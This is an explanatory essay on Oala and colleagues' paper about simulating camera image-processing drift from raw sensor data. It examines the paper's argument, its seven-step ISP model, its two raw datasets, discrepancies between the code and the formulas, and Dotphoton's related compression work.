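# Luis Oala and colleagues on data models and dataset drift in optical images

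## Dataset drift and the case for physically faithful tests

*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* is a paper by Luis Oala, Marco Aversa and eleven co-authors. A first version appeared in 2022, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2023. It is about image-recognition systems that work well on pictures from one camera and badly on pictures from another. One cause is a change in the processing that turns a sensor's readings into a colour picture. The authors argue that to test a system properly for this problem, engineers must start from the sensor's readings and an explicit mathematical model of the processing. Oala, who worked at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin and at the Swiss company Dotphoton, had put early code and data online in August 2021 under the name Lens to Logit.

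### From sensor to picture

The lens of a digital camera focuses light onto a sensor, which records one number per pixel. That grid of numbers is the raw image. It lacks full colour because each pixel sits behind a single coloured filter. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, half the filters are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Aversa's doctoral thesis, *Integration of Physical Prior Knowledge in Machine Learning Imaging Workflows* (2024), which has a chapter on the same work, explains that this layout mimics the human eye's greater sensitivity to green. On a screen, a raw image looks like a grey photograph with a fine grid over it.

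Image signal processing (ISP) is the chain of steps that turns a raw image into a finished picture. The steps, seven of which the paper models, fill in the two missing colours at each pixel, balance the colours, sharpen edges, suppress noise and adjust brightness. The whole chain can be written as a function Φ that maps a raw image x to a colour picture Φ(x). Other work on camera pipelines uses the same description, including *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), which adds that every stage can introduce its own distortions.

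Many of these steps can use one of several algorithms, and manufacturers choose differently. Suppose two laboratories photograph the same white blood cell and their sensors return identical raw images. One camera sharpens strongly, so the edge of the nucleus is crisp with a faint halo. The other smooths away noise, along with some of the grain inside the cell. A pathologist might well name the same cell type from either picture, but a neural network trained only on the first laboratory's pictures might not. Oala and colleagues call this network, which classifies the finished picture or marks out regions in it, the task model.

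### What counts as drift

Researchers use "dataset drift" for many kinds of change in a system's input. Oala and colleagues use it for one. Let X be a random raw image and Y its correct label, say the type of cell. Training uses the processing Φ, and the place of use has another processing Φ′. The task model learns from pairs (Φ(X), Y) and later receives pairs (Φ′(X), Y). Dataset drift is the case where the two kinds of pair follow different probability distributions:

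law of (Φ(X), Y) ≠ law of (Φ′(X), Y)

The raw data X and the labels Y stay the same, as do the patients, the stain on the slide, the lighting and the sensor. Only the processing changes. Oala and colleagues point out that work on distributional robustness typically assumes that something has changed between training and use without specifying what. With X fixed, an engineer can run a controlled experiment by processing each recorded raw image both ways, keeping its label, and comparing the task model's errors on the two versions. Any difference must be due to the changed processing, Φ′.

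Drift in this sense can be harmless, since the task model may still get every answer right when the distributions differ. A drop in accuracy can also come from lost information rather than a fragile task model. If Φ′ smooths away the granules that separate two cell types, no network could recover them from the picture. Oala and colleagues note that some works would call their drift covariate shift. Strictly, covariate shift leaves the relation between picture and label fixed, but heavy processing can change that relation.

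Some of the examples do not strictly fit the formula. Aversa describes a model that moves from one hospital's high-resolution scanner to another hospital's scanner with lower resolution and different optics. This changes X itself, so the case falls outside the definition it is meant to illustrate. A second example, a model trained on iPhone pictures and then used on a Samsung phone, fits only partly, because the phones differ in their sensors and lenses as well as their processing.

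### Three ways of testing

Engineers already have two ways to test a task model against drift. In augmentation testing, they add noise, blur or other corruptions to finished pictures. In catalogue testing, they collect labelled pictures from other real cameras or sites and reserve them for the test. Oala and colleagues propose a third way, in which recorded raw images pass through an explicit mathematical model of the ISP, called a data model, and engineers vary that model.

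They compare the three methods on whether an engineer can simulate test cases at will, whether those cases are physically faithful, and whether the method supplies gradients. A picture v is physically faithful to a drift if the new processing, Φ′, can produce it from a raw image that can occur. In symbols, v ∈ Φ′[𝒳], where 𝒳 is the set of those raw images and Φ′[𝒳] is the set of pictures Φ′ produces from them. The gradients measure how the task model's error responds to a small change in each processing setting.

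| | Augmentation testing | Catalogue testing | Data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases can be simulated | yes | no | yes |
| Test cases are physically faithful | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
| Gradients for the processing settings | no | no | yes |

The last row favours the proposal by design, because the paper words it as "differentiable data model", which a method without a data model cannot have. The row still matters because the paper uses gradients for two purposes: to search for processing settings that harm a task model, and to train the processing together with the task model. The table omits the greatest strength of catalogue testing, which is that pictures from a second hospital carry every difference between the two sites at once, including lens, sensor and stain. However, collecting them is slow and expensive, the test set is fixed afterwards, and nobody can trace a drop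 in accuracy to a single cause.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the third method comes down to four premises.

1. Differences in processing are a common cause of drift.
2. A test supports a decision to deploy a task model only if its test cases could occur where the model will run.
3. A finished picture with noise added need not be a picture that any camera produces.
4. Raw data and a data model together guarantee that the test picture is one that the stated processing can produce.

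For the first premise, the paper offers a mechanism and calls the ISP a "dominant" source of drift, but it doesn't measure how much drift the ISP accounts for. Later evidence supports a weaker claim. In *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) photographed five drinking vessels with six webcams under conditions as constant as they could make them, then ran the pictures through a standard pretrained classifier. Changing the camera could change the classifier's top answer, particularly against complex backgrounds, even between cameras with similar fields of view. But the webcams differed in lens, sensor and ISP together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the ISP. The argument requires only that processing differs between sites and sometimes matters, so it can stand even if processing isn't the main source of drift.

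The second premise is the most contestable. Oala and colleagues argue briefly that a test result is no more reliable than its parts, so results from unfaithful pictures are of limited use for decisions. Yet a test can predict failures without resembling them. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene on pictures with 15 artificial corruptions and on real pictures of snow, fog, rain and night. Across networks, the average score under artificial corruption correlated with the real-world score at 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The correlation varied widely by condition. It was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Scores under artificial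 frost correlated better with scores in real fog (0.680) than scores under artificial fog did, so what a corruption is meant to imitate is evidently a poor clue to what it predicts.

An earlier and larger study points the other way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Part of the disagreement probably lies in the yardstick. Taori and colleagues first remove what a model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, its effective robustness is

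ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where β is the shifted accuracy typical of models with that standard accuracy. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the scores themselves, and a network that is simply better tends to score higher on everything. The tasks and the shifts differ as well. Neither study isolates a change of ISP. Oala and colleagues cite Taori and colleagues for the point that perturbing a finished picture can create artefacts unfaithful to camera physics, but the experiments there compare edited with unedited photographs, which is a different contrast.

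So premise 2 is too strong. An unfaithful test can help an engineer choose between models if someone has first shown that its results correlate with performance under the real shift. But the correlation only lets the engineer rank the models. A hospital deciding whether to switch a system on needs to know what accuracy to expect at the second laboratory. A faithful test can estimate that accuracy directly, provided Φ′ matches the laboratory's processing.

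#### Counting dimensions

The paper states its third premise more cautiously than it needs to, saying only that a picture with noise added "might not" be one that any data model can produce. Counting dimensions supports a stronger claim for Gaussian noise, the usual kind. A raw image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 65,536 numbers, while its colour picture has three values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. Ordinary processing steps are smooth enough that the pictures Φ′ can reach form a sheet of at most 65,536 dimensions inside a space of 196,608. Such a sheet has no volume in that space, just as a curve drawn through a room has no volume. Gaussian noise is drawn separately for each pixel and each colour, so it pushes a picture in all 196,608 directions at once, and the probability that the noisy picture lands on the sheet is zero. Adding a thousand continuous controls to the pipeline would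 raise the sheet's maximum only to 66,536 dimensions.

Stored pictures take whole-number values, so we can count them but not, strictly, measure their volume. With 16 bits for each raw value and 8 bits for each colour value, at most one in 2^524,288 of all possible pictures is reachable.

This argument proves too much, because noise far too faint to alter any prediction also takes a picture off the sheet, and the definition has no notion of being nearly faithful. The premise has practical weight because there is evidence that networks respond differently to noise that has gone through a camera's processing and noise added afterwards. In *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*, Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) trained the same noise-removing network on different kinds of artificial noise and tested it on real phone pictures, measuring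 closeness to a clean reference in decibels (higher is better). Untreated iPhone 8 pictures scored 32.4. The network trained on plain Gaussian noise left the score almost unchanged at 32.3, while the network trained on noise passed through a simulated camera pipeline raised it to 35.2. On a Samsung Galaxy S7, the second network's gain was smaller, from 41.1 to 42.5. These figures establish that the two kinds of noise differ, but they come from removing noise rather than classifying cells, so they don't settle how much the difference would affect a cell classifier.

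Random noise is also only one of the corruptions in use. Brightening every finished picture by the same rule g adds a step to the pipeline, g after Φ, and every result is faithful to that longer pipeline. Even adding a fixed pattern of speckles ξ meets the definition, because the rule that sends x to Φ(x) + ξ is also a function from raw images to colour pictures. The definition can therefore exclude such corruptions only once someone has fixed which functions count as camera processing. The paper does this by example, through the common steps it models, and explicitly allows users to reorder them or add more.

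#### What the guarantee covers

Premise 4 is true by construction, because processing a recorded raw image x with Φ′ gives a picture Φ′(x) that Φ′ can produce. But real devices may not use Φ′. Four of the paper's twelve test pipelines fill in missing colours by bilinear interpolation, a simple average of neighbouring pixels, which Jaroensri and colleagues describe as rare in real consumer cameras, though laboratory microscopes may be different. Copying a particular device is also hard. Jaroensri and colleagues tried to reproduce three phones' own pictures from the phones' raw images, using over 70 adjustable parameters and some tuning by hand, and reached average scores of 28.9 to 30.8 decibels. They judged the noise patterns similar on the whole, though their version of some pictures was too smooth. Oala and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires access to raw data and knowledge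 of how the target pipeline works.

Physical faithfulness also does not depend on how likely an image is. The definition requires only that the processing be consistent. The 2026 framework for evaluating ISP pipelines models sensor noise as approximately Gaussian, and under a Gaussian model any grid of values has some chance of occurring. Pure static is therefore a possible raw image, and the picture a camera would make from it is physically faithful. In practice, the test cases look like realistic cells or streets because the engineer starts from photographs of them.

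### What lies outside the model

Oala and colleagues acknowledge that their data models cover changes in the ISP but nothing earlier in the camera. For their microscope images, they name the colour filters, the way the optics smear a point of light, and mechanical drift as further sources of variation. For their drone images, they list the lens, its aperture, the ISO setting and the gain applied to pixel values. Including any of these in a physically faithful way would require extending the models.

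This restriction also applies to the paper's leading use case, in which an engineer wants to know how a task model would perform on another laboratory's microscope without travelling there. *RAWDet-7* (2026), a benchmark for detecting objects in raw images, notes that raw data differ considerably between sensors and that bit depths can differ too. Passing laboratory A's raw images through laboratory B's processing therefore combines A's sensor with B's processing, producing images that neither laboratory would take. The test isolates the effect of B's processing, as intended, but it predicts the task model's accuracy at B only if the two laboratories' sensors and optics are very similar.

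*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, by Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), shows how much the earlier stages can matter. They displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, varying ISO, shutter speed, aperture and the room's lamps. Existing digital augmentations did not cover the resulting changes, and adding such photographs to the training data made classifiers more robust, even on a conventional test with artificial corruptions. Some settings were so extreme that essential features of the object disappeared from the photograph. No choice of Φ′ can recover those features, because the ISP receives only the sensor's signal.

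## The camera model and the two raw datasets

The data model starts from the sensor's signal. Oala and colleagues divide the 16-bit readings by 65,535, so that every value lies between 0 and 1, and then apply seven functions in a fixed order, starting from the right:

Φ = gamma ∘ denoise ∘ sharpen ∘ colour ∘ white balance ∘ demosaic ∘ black level

### The seven steps

A sensor returns values above zero even in complete darkness. Black level correction subtracts this offset. The Bayer pattern repeats in blocks of two by two pixels, and each of the four positions k in the block has its own offset bₖ:

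v = x − bₖ

Subtracting a constant removes only the average of the thermal and readout noise. The random part stays in the image, although the appendix describes this step as removing the noise.

Demosaicing fills in the missing colours. In the bilinear method, a red pixel's green value is the average of the four green pixels beside it, and its blue value is the average of the four blue pixels at its corners. The paper also uses two more elaborate methods from a standard software package. Malvar2004 corrects the average using the colour the sensor recorded at that pixel, and Menon2007 estimates which way an edge runs and interpolates along it.

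White balance multiplies each colour channel c by a gain w_c, so that a grey object looks grey whatever the colour of the lamp. Colour correction then mixes the channels with a three-by-three matrix M:

(r′, g′, b′) = M (r, g, b)

Each new colour can draw on all three old ones, and the results can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

For sharpening, the pipeline first converts the picture to a format called YUV, which has one channel for brightness and two for colour. The sharpening filter multiplies each value by five and subtracts its four neighbours:

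v′ = 5v − (v_up + v_down + v_left + v_right)

This changes nothing in a flat region, because five times a value minus four times the same value is the original value. At an edge, it exaggerates the step. Where a region of 0.2 meets a region of 0.4, the pixels on either side of the border become 0.0 and 0.6. The other option, unsharp masking, subtracts a blurred copy from the picture and adds the difference back to the picture.

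Sharpening also amplifies noise. If the noise were independent between pixels, the filter above would multiply its standard deviation by √29, or about 5.4. The next step therefore removes noise, either with a Gaussian filter, which takes a weighted average over nearby pixels, or with a median filter, which takes the middle value in a window three pixels wide. The pipeline then converts the picture back to red, green and blue.

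Finally, gamma correction cuts off everything below 0 or above 1 and raises what remains to the power 1/γ:

v′ = v^(1/γ)

With the usual γ of 2.2, this lifts dark values far more than bright ones in proportion: 0.01 becomes 0.12, while 0.5 becomes 0.73.

The list is conventional, but the order is partly a choice. *Beyond RGB* (Gamrian, 2025) gives a similar list but puts noise reduction before colour correction and sharpening last. It also describes the ISP as producing an 8-bit picture, whereas the formulas here include no rounding to 8 bits. Oala and colleagues also leave out compression, because the images are small and earlier work had already examined its effects.

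### One pixel, worked through

In this example, the sensor recorded 0.45 at a red pixel in a flat region, and the neighbouring green and blue pixels average 0.30 and 0.20. All four black levels are 0.05, the white-balance gains are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the colour matrix is the identity (which changes nothing), and γ is 2.2. Sharpening and denoising don't change a flat region, so only black level, white balance and gamma alter the numbers. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a black level of 0.03.

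| Red, green, blue | Black level 0.05 | Black level 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value and neighbours' averages | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 |
| After black level correction | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.17 |
| After white balance | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.21, 0.216, 0.17 |
| After gamma correction | 0.48, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.45 |

The change of 0.02 was the same for every channel, but by the end red has risen by about 0.011, green by 0.017 and blue by 0.025. Calculus explains the difference. If u is a channel's value after white balance, the finished value changes with the black level b at the rate

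∂v/∂b = −w_c · (1/γ) · u^(1/γ − 1)

which is about −0.55 for red, −0.87 for green and −1.28 for blue. Blue moves most because it has the largest gain and the lowest value, and gamma correction is steepest for low values. In a real picture the shift would also vary from place to place, with dark areas changing more than bright ones. Adding a constant to the finished picture would not reproduce this pattern.

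### Twelve fixed pipelines

The static version of the data model has three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods, which combine into 12 pipelines. The paper labels each pipeline by its components, so "bi,s,ga" stands for bilinear demosaicing, the sharpening filter and Gaussian denoising.

The other four steps, which control overall colour and brightness, keep the same settings in all twelve. This limits the variation considerably. The twelve versions of a picture differ mainly in how they render edges, grain and fine detail, and they don't include changes a person would notice at once, such as a warmer white balance or a different gamma. None of the twelve copies a particular microscope or drone. Oala and colleagues present them as possible examples, which an engineer would replace with models of the relevant devices.

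### Settings with gradients

The parametrized version keeps the seven steps but treats their settings as variables θ, which an algorithm can adjust. The paper's formulas give 78 variables: 4 black levels, 27 demosaicing weights, 3 gains, 9 matrix entries, 9 sharpening weights, 25 denoising weights and γ. This version is meant to equal one static pipeline, bi,s,ga, at suitable values of θ. It has no counterpart for the median filter or for Menon2007's choice of direction, so gradient-based experiments cover variations on only one of the twelve pipelines.

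The rate calculated above for the black level is one such gradient, at a single pixel. Software can calculate the rates for all 78 settings together by backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the task model's error and works backwards through the task model and then the processing steps, multiplying the rates of change along the way.

The calculation requires each step to have a slope, and all of them do except the cut-off before gamma correction, which has no slope at the corners of its graph, at 0 and 1. Oala and colleagues assume that the probability of a value falling exactly on a corner is zero, which makes the pipeline differentiable "almost everywhere". The flat parts of the graph beyond the corners have a larger practical effect. The slope there is zero, so a pixel channel that has gone past 0 or 1 gives no information about how to change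 the earlier settings.

Several settings also have overlapping effects. Doubling the red gain and halving the first column of the colour matrix leaves every picture unchanged. Sharpening and Gaussian denoising both compute weighted sums of neighbouring values, so one can partly undo the other, and their order makes no difference away from the picture's borders. A search over the settings can therefore find harmful or helpful pictures without showing that any one step is responsible.

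#### The formulas and the released code

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2023), in *raw2logit*, released the software for both versions, usually called Raw2Logit. It lets a reader check a puzzling formula in the paper's appendix. Equation 29 gives the bilinear demosaicing weights as

| Red and blue, as printed | Green, as printed |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
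| 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |

These are swapped. In the example above, the printed weights would double the green value at the red pixel, from 0.25 to 0.50 after black level correction. They would also set its blue value to zero, because the nearest blue pixels are at the corners, where the printed weights are zero. The code file *raw2logit/processing/pipeline_torch.py* assigns the weights correctly, so the error is only in the text. Aversa repeats it in the thesis.

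The same file departs from the formulas in ways that do affect the output. The paper's equation sharpens all three YUV channels, but the code sharpens and denoises only the brightness channel. The code also sets the lower cut-off at 0.00001 instead of 0, because it calculates the gamma step with a logarithm, which is undefined at zero.

The largest departure comes after gamma correction, where the code adds batch normalisation by default. The paper's code listing includes this layer, but its seven formulas do not. During training, the layer rescales each colour channel to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across all the pictures that the network processes together. The result no longer lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on the other pictures in the group, so strictly it is not a function Φ of one raw image. The rescaling would also cancel any change that only brightened a whole channel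 by a constant factor.

These differences complicate the claim that the parametrized version can equal a static pipeline. A check in the file runs a drone image through both and prints the difference, but the line that would require the outputs to match is inactive. The two versions also handle pixels beyond the image border differently.

Anyone repeating the experiments should also set the training options by hand. The example commands on Oala and colleagues' code page train a classifier for 5 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.00001, but their paper reports 100 epochs at 0.0001.

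### Raw-Microscopy

The first dataset contains 940 images of white blood cells, each 256 by 256 pixels. A laboratory at HEPIA, an engineering school in Geneva, took them over two months with one custom-built microscope. The slides came from a commercial supplier and carried blood smears from healthy people, so the dataset has no leukaemia cells, for example. One trained specialist labelled every image, viewing the cells from each smear in random order.

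The label scheme has nine classes, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Class | Images |
|---|---|
| Typical lymphocyte | 230 |
| Segmented neutrophil | 216 |
| Monocyte | 191 |
| Smudge cell or debris | 163 |
| Eosinophil | 54 |
| Atypical lymphocyte | 30 |
| No class assigned | 30 |
| Basophil | 18 |
| Band neutrophil | 8 |

About a fifth of the images fall into the debris and unassigned classes, which are not cell types in the ordinary sense. A classifier that always answered "typical lymphocyte" would be right 24.5% of the time. The dataset has only eight band neutrophils (a less mature form of neutrophil), even though the team deliberately looked for rare cells. That is far too few to measure how well a classifier recognises them, and misclassifying all eight would barely lower overall accuracy.

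For each dataset, the paper includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how the dataset was created. In the one for Raw-Microscopy, Oala and colleagues acknowledge that specialists disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about cell types, but expect stable labels because the cells are normal. Only one annotator labeled the cells, so nobody can measure how often a second would have disagreed.

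Using one microscope suits the paper's purpose because the lighting, optics and focusing procedure stay the same, which makes the effect of a controlled change in processing easier to isolate. But the dataset has no images from a second real site to compare with a simulated one.

### Raw-Drone

The second dataset is for segmentation, in which the task model must mark the pixels that belong to cars. (The paper often calls this task "regression".) The images come from a DJI Mavic 2 Pro, a commercial drone, hovering at 250 metres. One pixel covers about 6 centimetres of ground, so a tile of 256 by 256 pixels is roughly 15 metres across. The team set the aperture to f/8 so that the lens's blur, relative to pixel size, would resemble that of high-resolution satellite images.

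All 548 tiles come from 12 photographs. Each photograph measures 3,648 by 5,472 pixels and has room for 294 whole tiles, or 3,528 across all 12. The dataset keeps only tiles with at least one car pixel, so it cannot be used to measure how often a task model would falsely detect cars in an empty field. The tiles do not overlap, but many come from the same photograph and so share its light and surroundings. Oala and colleagues split the data at random, so a tile can be in the training set and its neighbour in the test set.

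A Dotphoton employee and a doctoral student funded by the company drew the car masks by hand. According to the datasheet, the masks are imprecise at the edges of cars.

### What the totals count

The abstract's totals are large because each raw image in these two small collections has six extra versions at other light intensities and twelve processed versions, one per static pipeline.

| | Raw-Microscopy | Raw-Drone | Together |
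|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 940 | 548 | 1,488 |
| Intensity variants (× 6) | 5,640 | 3,288 | 8,928 |
| Processed images (× 12) | 11,280 | 6,576 | 17,856 |
| All images | 17,860 | 10,412 | 28,272 |

Two of the paper's figures are easy to confuse. The two datasets together contain 17,856 processed images, while Raw-Microscopy alone contains 17,860 images of every kind. What anyone can learn about new cells or new streets is limited by the 1,488 raw images, because the other 26,784 images show the same cells and cars again.

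### How raw the data are

The drone images are fully raw. The sensor has a Bayer pattern, and the camera saved one reading per pixel. The file format stores each 12-bit reading as a 16-bit number by multiplying it by 16.

The microscope took the blue, green and red channels through three separate filters, centred on 450, 525 and 620 nanometres. The team then built the grid of a Bayer camera from these channels. At each pixel they kept the value from one filter and discarded the other two, and they rescaled the channels to match the light that real Bayer filters let through. For this they used Jetraw, commercial software from Dotphoton, which employed several of the authors.

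No camera recorded these 940 grids in this form; they simulate a Bayer camera's output using real measurements. The datasheet describes the procedure under preprocessing, although an earlier answer calls the images "raw unprocessed". The individual values do derive from sensor readings, without sharpening or gamma correction. They are therefore much closer to sensor data than raw values estimated from finished pictures, an alternative that Oala and colleagues reject. But rescaling a channel by one factor can match only how much light a filter passes, not which wavelengths.

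Because the team measured all three colours at every pixel, it could also have checked each demosaicing method against the true values. But the released collection contains only the assembled grids and images made from them, according to its record.

According to the datasheets, Jetraw generated the intensity variants from the original images, using a physical model based on calibration of the sensor. The code page and the dataset record by Oala and colleagues, however, describe them as variations "measured" at six intensities. The folder names suggest levels from 1% to 75% of the original intensity.

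Simulating dim light requires adding noise as well as scaling down the pixel readings. The number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average fluctuates by about 100. At 1% of the light it would collect 100 and fluctuate by 10, but dividing the original readings by 100 gives a fluctuation of only 1. Comparing the simulation with real exposures in dim light is the way to check whether it has added the missing noise. Because Jetraw is a commercial product, the public code alone cannot regenerate the variants.

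"Raw" covers recorded sensor values in Raw-Drone, assembled values in Raw-Microscopy, and simulated values in the intensity variants of both. Using assembled values weakens the claim that the processed microscope images are physically faithful. The stated pipeline can produce these images from the assembled grid, but a real Bayer camera on that microscope might not have recorded the same grid.

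## Dotphoton's raw-data work and the paper's reception

Dotphoton, based in Zug, designed Jetraw to compress raw images. Lossless compression saves space by exploiting patterns, so raw images are hard to compress because they contain so much random noise. Image Sensors World's *Swiss startup Dotphoton claims to achieve 10x lossless image compression* (2021) quotes Bruno Sanguinetti, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the data-models paper, as saying that a 16-bit sensor typically delivered 9 bits of entropy, most of it noise. Entropy is the minimum average number of bits per pixel that lossless compression needs, so the best possible ratio would be 16 to 9, or about 1.8:1. *Jetraw by Dotphoton*, a page from the scientific camera maker PCO, gives a limit of 2:1 for typical methods and a ratio of up to 10:1 for Jetraw, which would reduce each 16-bit pixel to 1.6 bits.

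### Replacing the noise

Jetraw reaches such ratios by discarding the original noise. According to *Data-centric AI workflow based on compressed raw images* (Aversa, Malik and colleagues, 2022), it first replaces the random noise with pseudorandom noise, which a computer generates by a fixed rule, and embeds the camera's calibration profile in the image. It then applies lossless compression, which is far more efficient because the software can recompute the pseudorandom noise. Nobody can recover the original readings exactly, and Aversa and colleagues acknowledge that the first step is "not lossless". Dotphoton's entry in the start-up listing of Applied ML Days, an AI conference, nevertheless describes the compression as lossless.

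The replacement is meant to preserve the three properties that Aversa and colleagues say make data raw: the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in others, each value comes from a known statistical distribution, and the average value correctly represents the average amount of light. Ordinary image signal processing destroys at least two of these. Demosaicing spreads one pixel's noise to its neighbours, and gamma correction shifts averages. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to read 0.1 or 0.3, its average is 0.2. Gamma correction turns 0.2 into 0.48, but the two corrected readings average only 0.46.

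A small bias in each pixel matters when software adds up many pixels. If 1,000 pixels each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 32, because independent errors partly cancel. A bias of 0.1 per pixel does not cancel, and adds 100 to the sum.

Pomarico, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) report in *Statistical distortion of supervised learning predictions in optical microscopy induced by image compression* that noise replacement lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.2 decibels per pixel. If they use the common convention of 20 times the logarithm of signal over noise, the noise grows by about 15%. The result also depends on good calibration. According to the Jetraw manual, the software needs the statistics of the individual camera, identified by serial number and settings, and the wrong identifier may reduce image quality.

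### The company's interest in the paper

If machine learning moved from finished pictures to raw images, more laboratories would need to store them, and Dotphoton would have more potential customers. The PCO camera behind Raw-Microscopy has 2,560 by 2,160 pixels, so one full 16-bit frame takes 11 megabytes. PCO has integrated Jetraw with its cameras so that users can save compressed raw files directly. Researchers at Samsung also describe a storage problem. *Raw-JPEG Adapter* (Afifi, Zhang and Brown, 2025) calls standard raw files impractical where storage is limited and proposes a reversible, learned transformation that prepares raw data for storage as JPEG.

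Four of the paper's thirteen authors list Dotphoton as an affiliation: Oala, Aversa, Christoph Clausen and Sanguinetti. According to Aversa's thesis, Aversa and Oala led the paper together, and Aversa led and ran the machine-learning experiments. Dotphoton paid for the drone data collection, and Dotphoton and the European Space Agency shared the cost of calibrating the drone's camera.

The other nine authors worked at Fraunhofer, HEPIA, the University of Glasgow, a Munich hospital and the Helmholtz research centre in Munich. HEPIA funded the microscope dataset, and Germany's research ministry supported part of the work. Oala and colleagues released both datasets, 12.1 gigabytes in total, under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. Anyone can use the data and the public code to rerun the main tests without buying Jetraw.

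The code page by Oala and colleagues mentions a server with experiment results and trained models, but the team removed its address to keep the submission anonymous.

Dotphoton's commercial interest is more relevant to the paper's recommendations than to its measurements. The paper's experiments do not compare Jetraw with a competing product, and a drop in accuracy of any size would not by itself sell compression software. But Oala and colleagues conclude that raw data must become more accessible to researchers, which Dotphoton also needs.

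### How compression changes predictions

Pomarico and colleagues did compare Dotphoton's method with alternatives. Pomarico and Jérôme Extermann of HEPIA wrote the study with Clausen, Sanguinetti and others, and all four also co-wrote the data-models paper. Clausen and Sanguinetti had applied for a patent on the compression method, so the company has a more direct stake in this study's result.

The study starts from the fact that two raw photographs of the same cell are never identical, because the noise differs. A model's predictions will vary slightly between them even without compression. The team calibrated each camera's noise and then, from one raw image, simulated ten others that the camera might equally well have recorded. The spread of the model's predictions across these images gives a standard deviation σ_raw. If χ_raw is the prediction from the original and χ_c the prediction from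 the compressed version, their standard score is

ε = (χ_raw − χ_c) / σ_raw

A score between −1 and 1 means that compression changed the prediction by less than one standard deviation of the variation due to sensor noise.

The first test image showed plastic microspheres under a microscope. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, marked which pixels belonged to a sphere. The team then compared each sphere's predicted area with the prediction from the raw image:

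| Version of the image | Average difference in area (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated raw images | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Dotphoton, about 7:1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Reduced from 16 to 8 bits, 2:1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| JPEG, 10:1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| JPEG, 100:1 | 2.9 | 10.3 |

Dotphoton's version behaves almost exactly like another raw exposure. The rows for 8 bits and for JPEG at 10:1 are nearly identical, which suggests that most of the JPEG's effect came from reducing the image to 8 bits. The study shows that Dotphoton's method beats common practice, but it did not test another lossy format that keeps more bits, so it does not show that noise replacement is the only way to do this.

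The effect was larger in a three-dimensional image of a mouse brain, where the model identified about 190,000 cell nuclei. Reducing the image to 8 bits changed the number of nuclei, their total volume and their total surface area by 15% to 20%, with standard scores of 366, 87 and 9. Dotphoton's compression changed them by 0.1% to 0.2%, with scores of −1.6, −0.9 and −0.1. In a second mouse brain, with the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease, the 8-bit version changed the measurements by around 5%.

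Dotphoton's method occasionally fails the study's own criterion, a score between −1 and 1. The scores for the number of nuclei and the total area of the microspheres (−2) both fall outside that range. Neither is alarming, since a normally distributed quantity falls outside it about a third of the time.

A high score does not necessarily mean serious harm either. The 8-bit version changed the total microsphere area by 2%, with a score above 50, so σ_raw must have been below 0.04% of the area. The effect of compression was clearly detectable, but many laboratories could tolerate a 2% error, whereas a 15% error in a count of nuclei is harder to ignore.

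The models were trained on raw images and then given compressed ones, which the team converted back to 16 bits where necessary. Oala and colleagues are concerned with this kind of mismatch between training and use, and the study is good evidence that it can change measurements. It provides little evidence about models trained on 8-bit images from the start. The benchmark was the model's own prediction from raw data, so the percentages measure changes in the output, which could in principle be improvements. The study tested the effect of compression on random forests, whereas the data-models paper tests neural networks and leaves compression out.

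### Emulating a satellite from a drone

Aversa and colleagues extended the use of raw data to the parts of a camera that the data-models paper excludes. They presented the work in Athens in September 2022, at a workshop on compressing data aboard spacecraft. They wanted to know, before a planned satellite was built, how well a neural network could find cars in its images. They started with 480 raw image patches taken from a height of 250 metres by the same model of drone as in Raw-Drone. They turned these into simulated images from STREEGO, a compact satellite telescope, at an altitude of 600 kilometres.

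The simulation first blurs the image as the telescope's mirror would, then smears it to imitate the satellite's motion. Next it rescales the brightness and merges pixels to match the coarser view from orbit. It then replaces the noise with pseudorandom noise that fits the satellite's sensor. Merging the pixels reduces the resolution by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. A drone pixel covers 6 centimetres of ground, so a simulated satellite pixel covers 0.6 to 1.2 metres, and a car 4.5 metres long spans about four to seven pixels.

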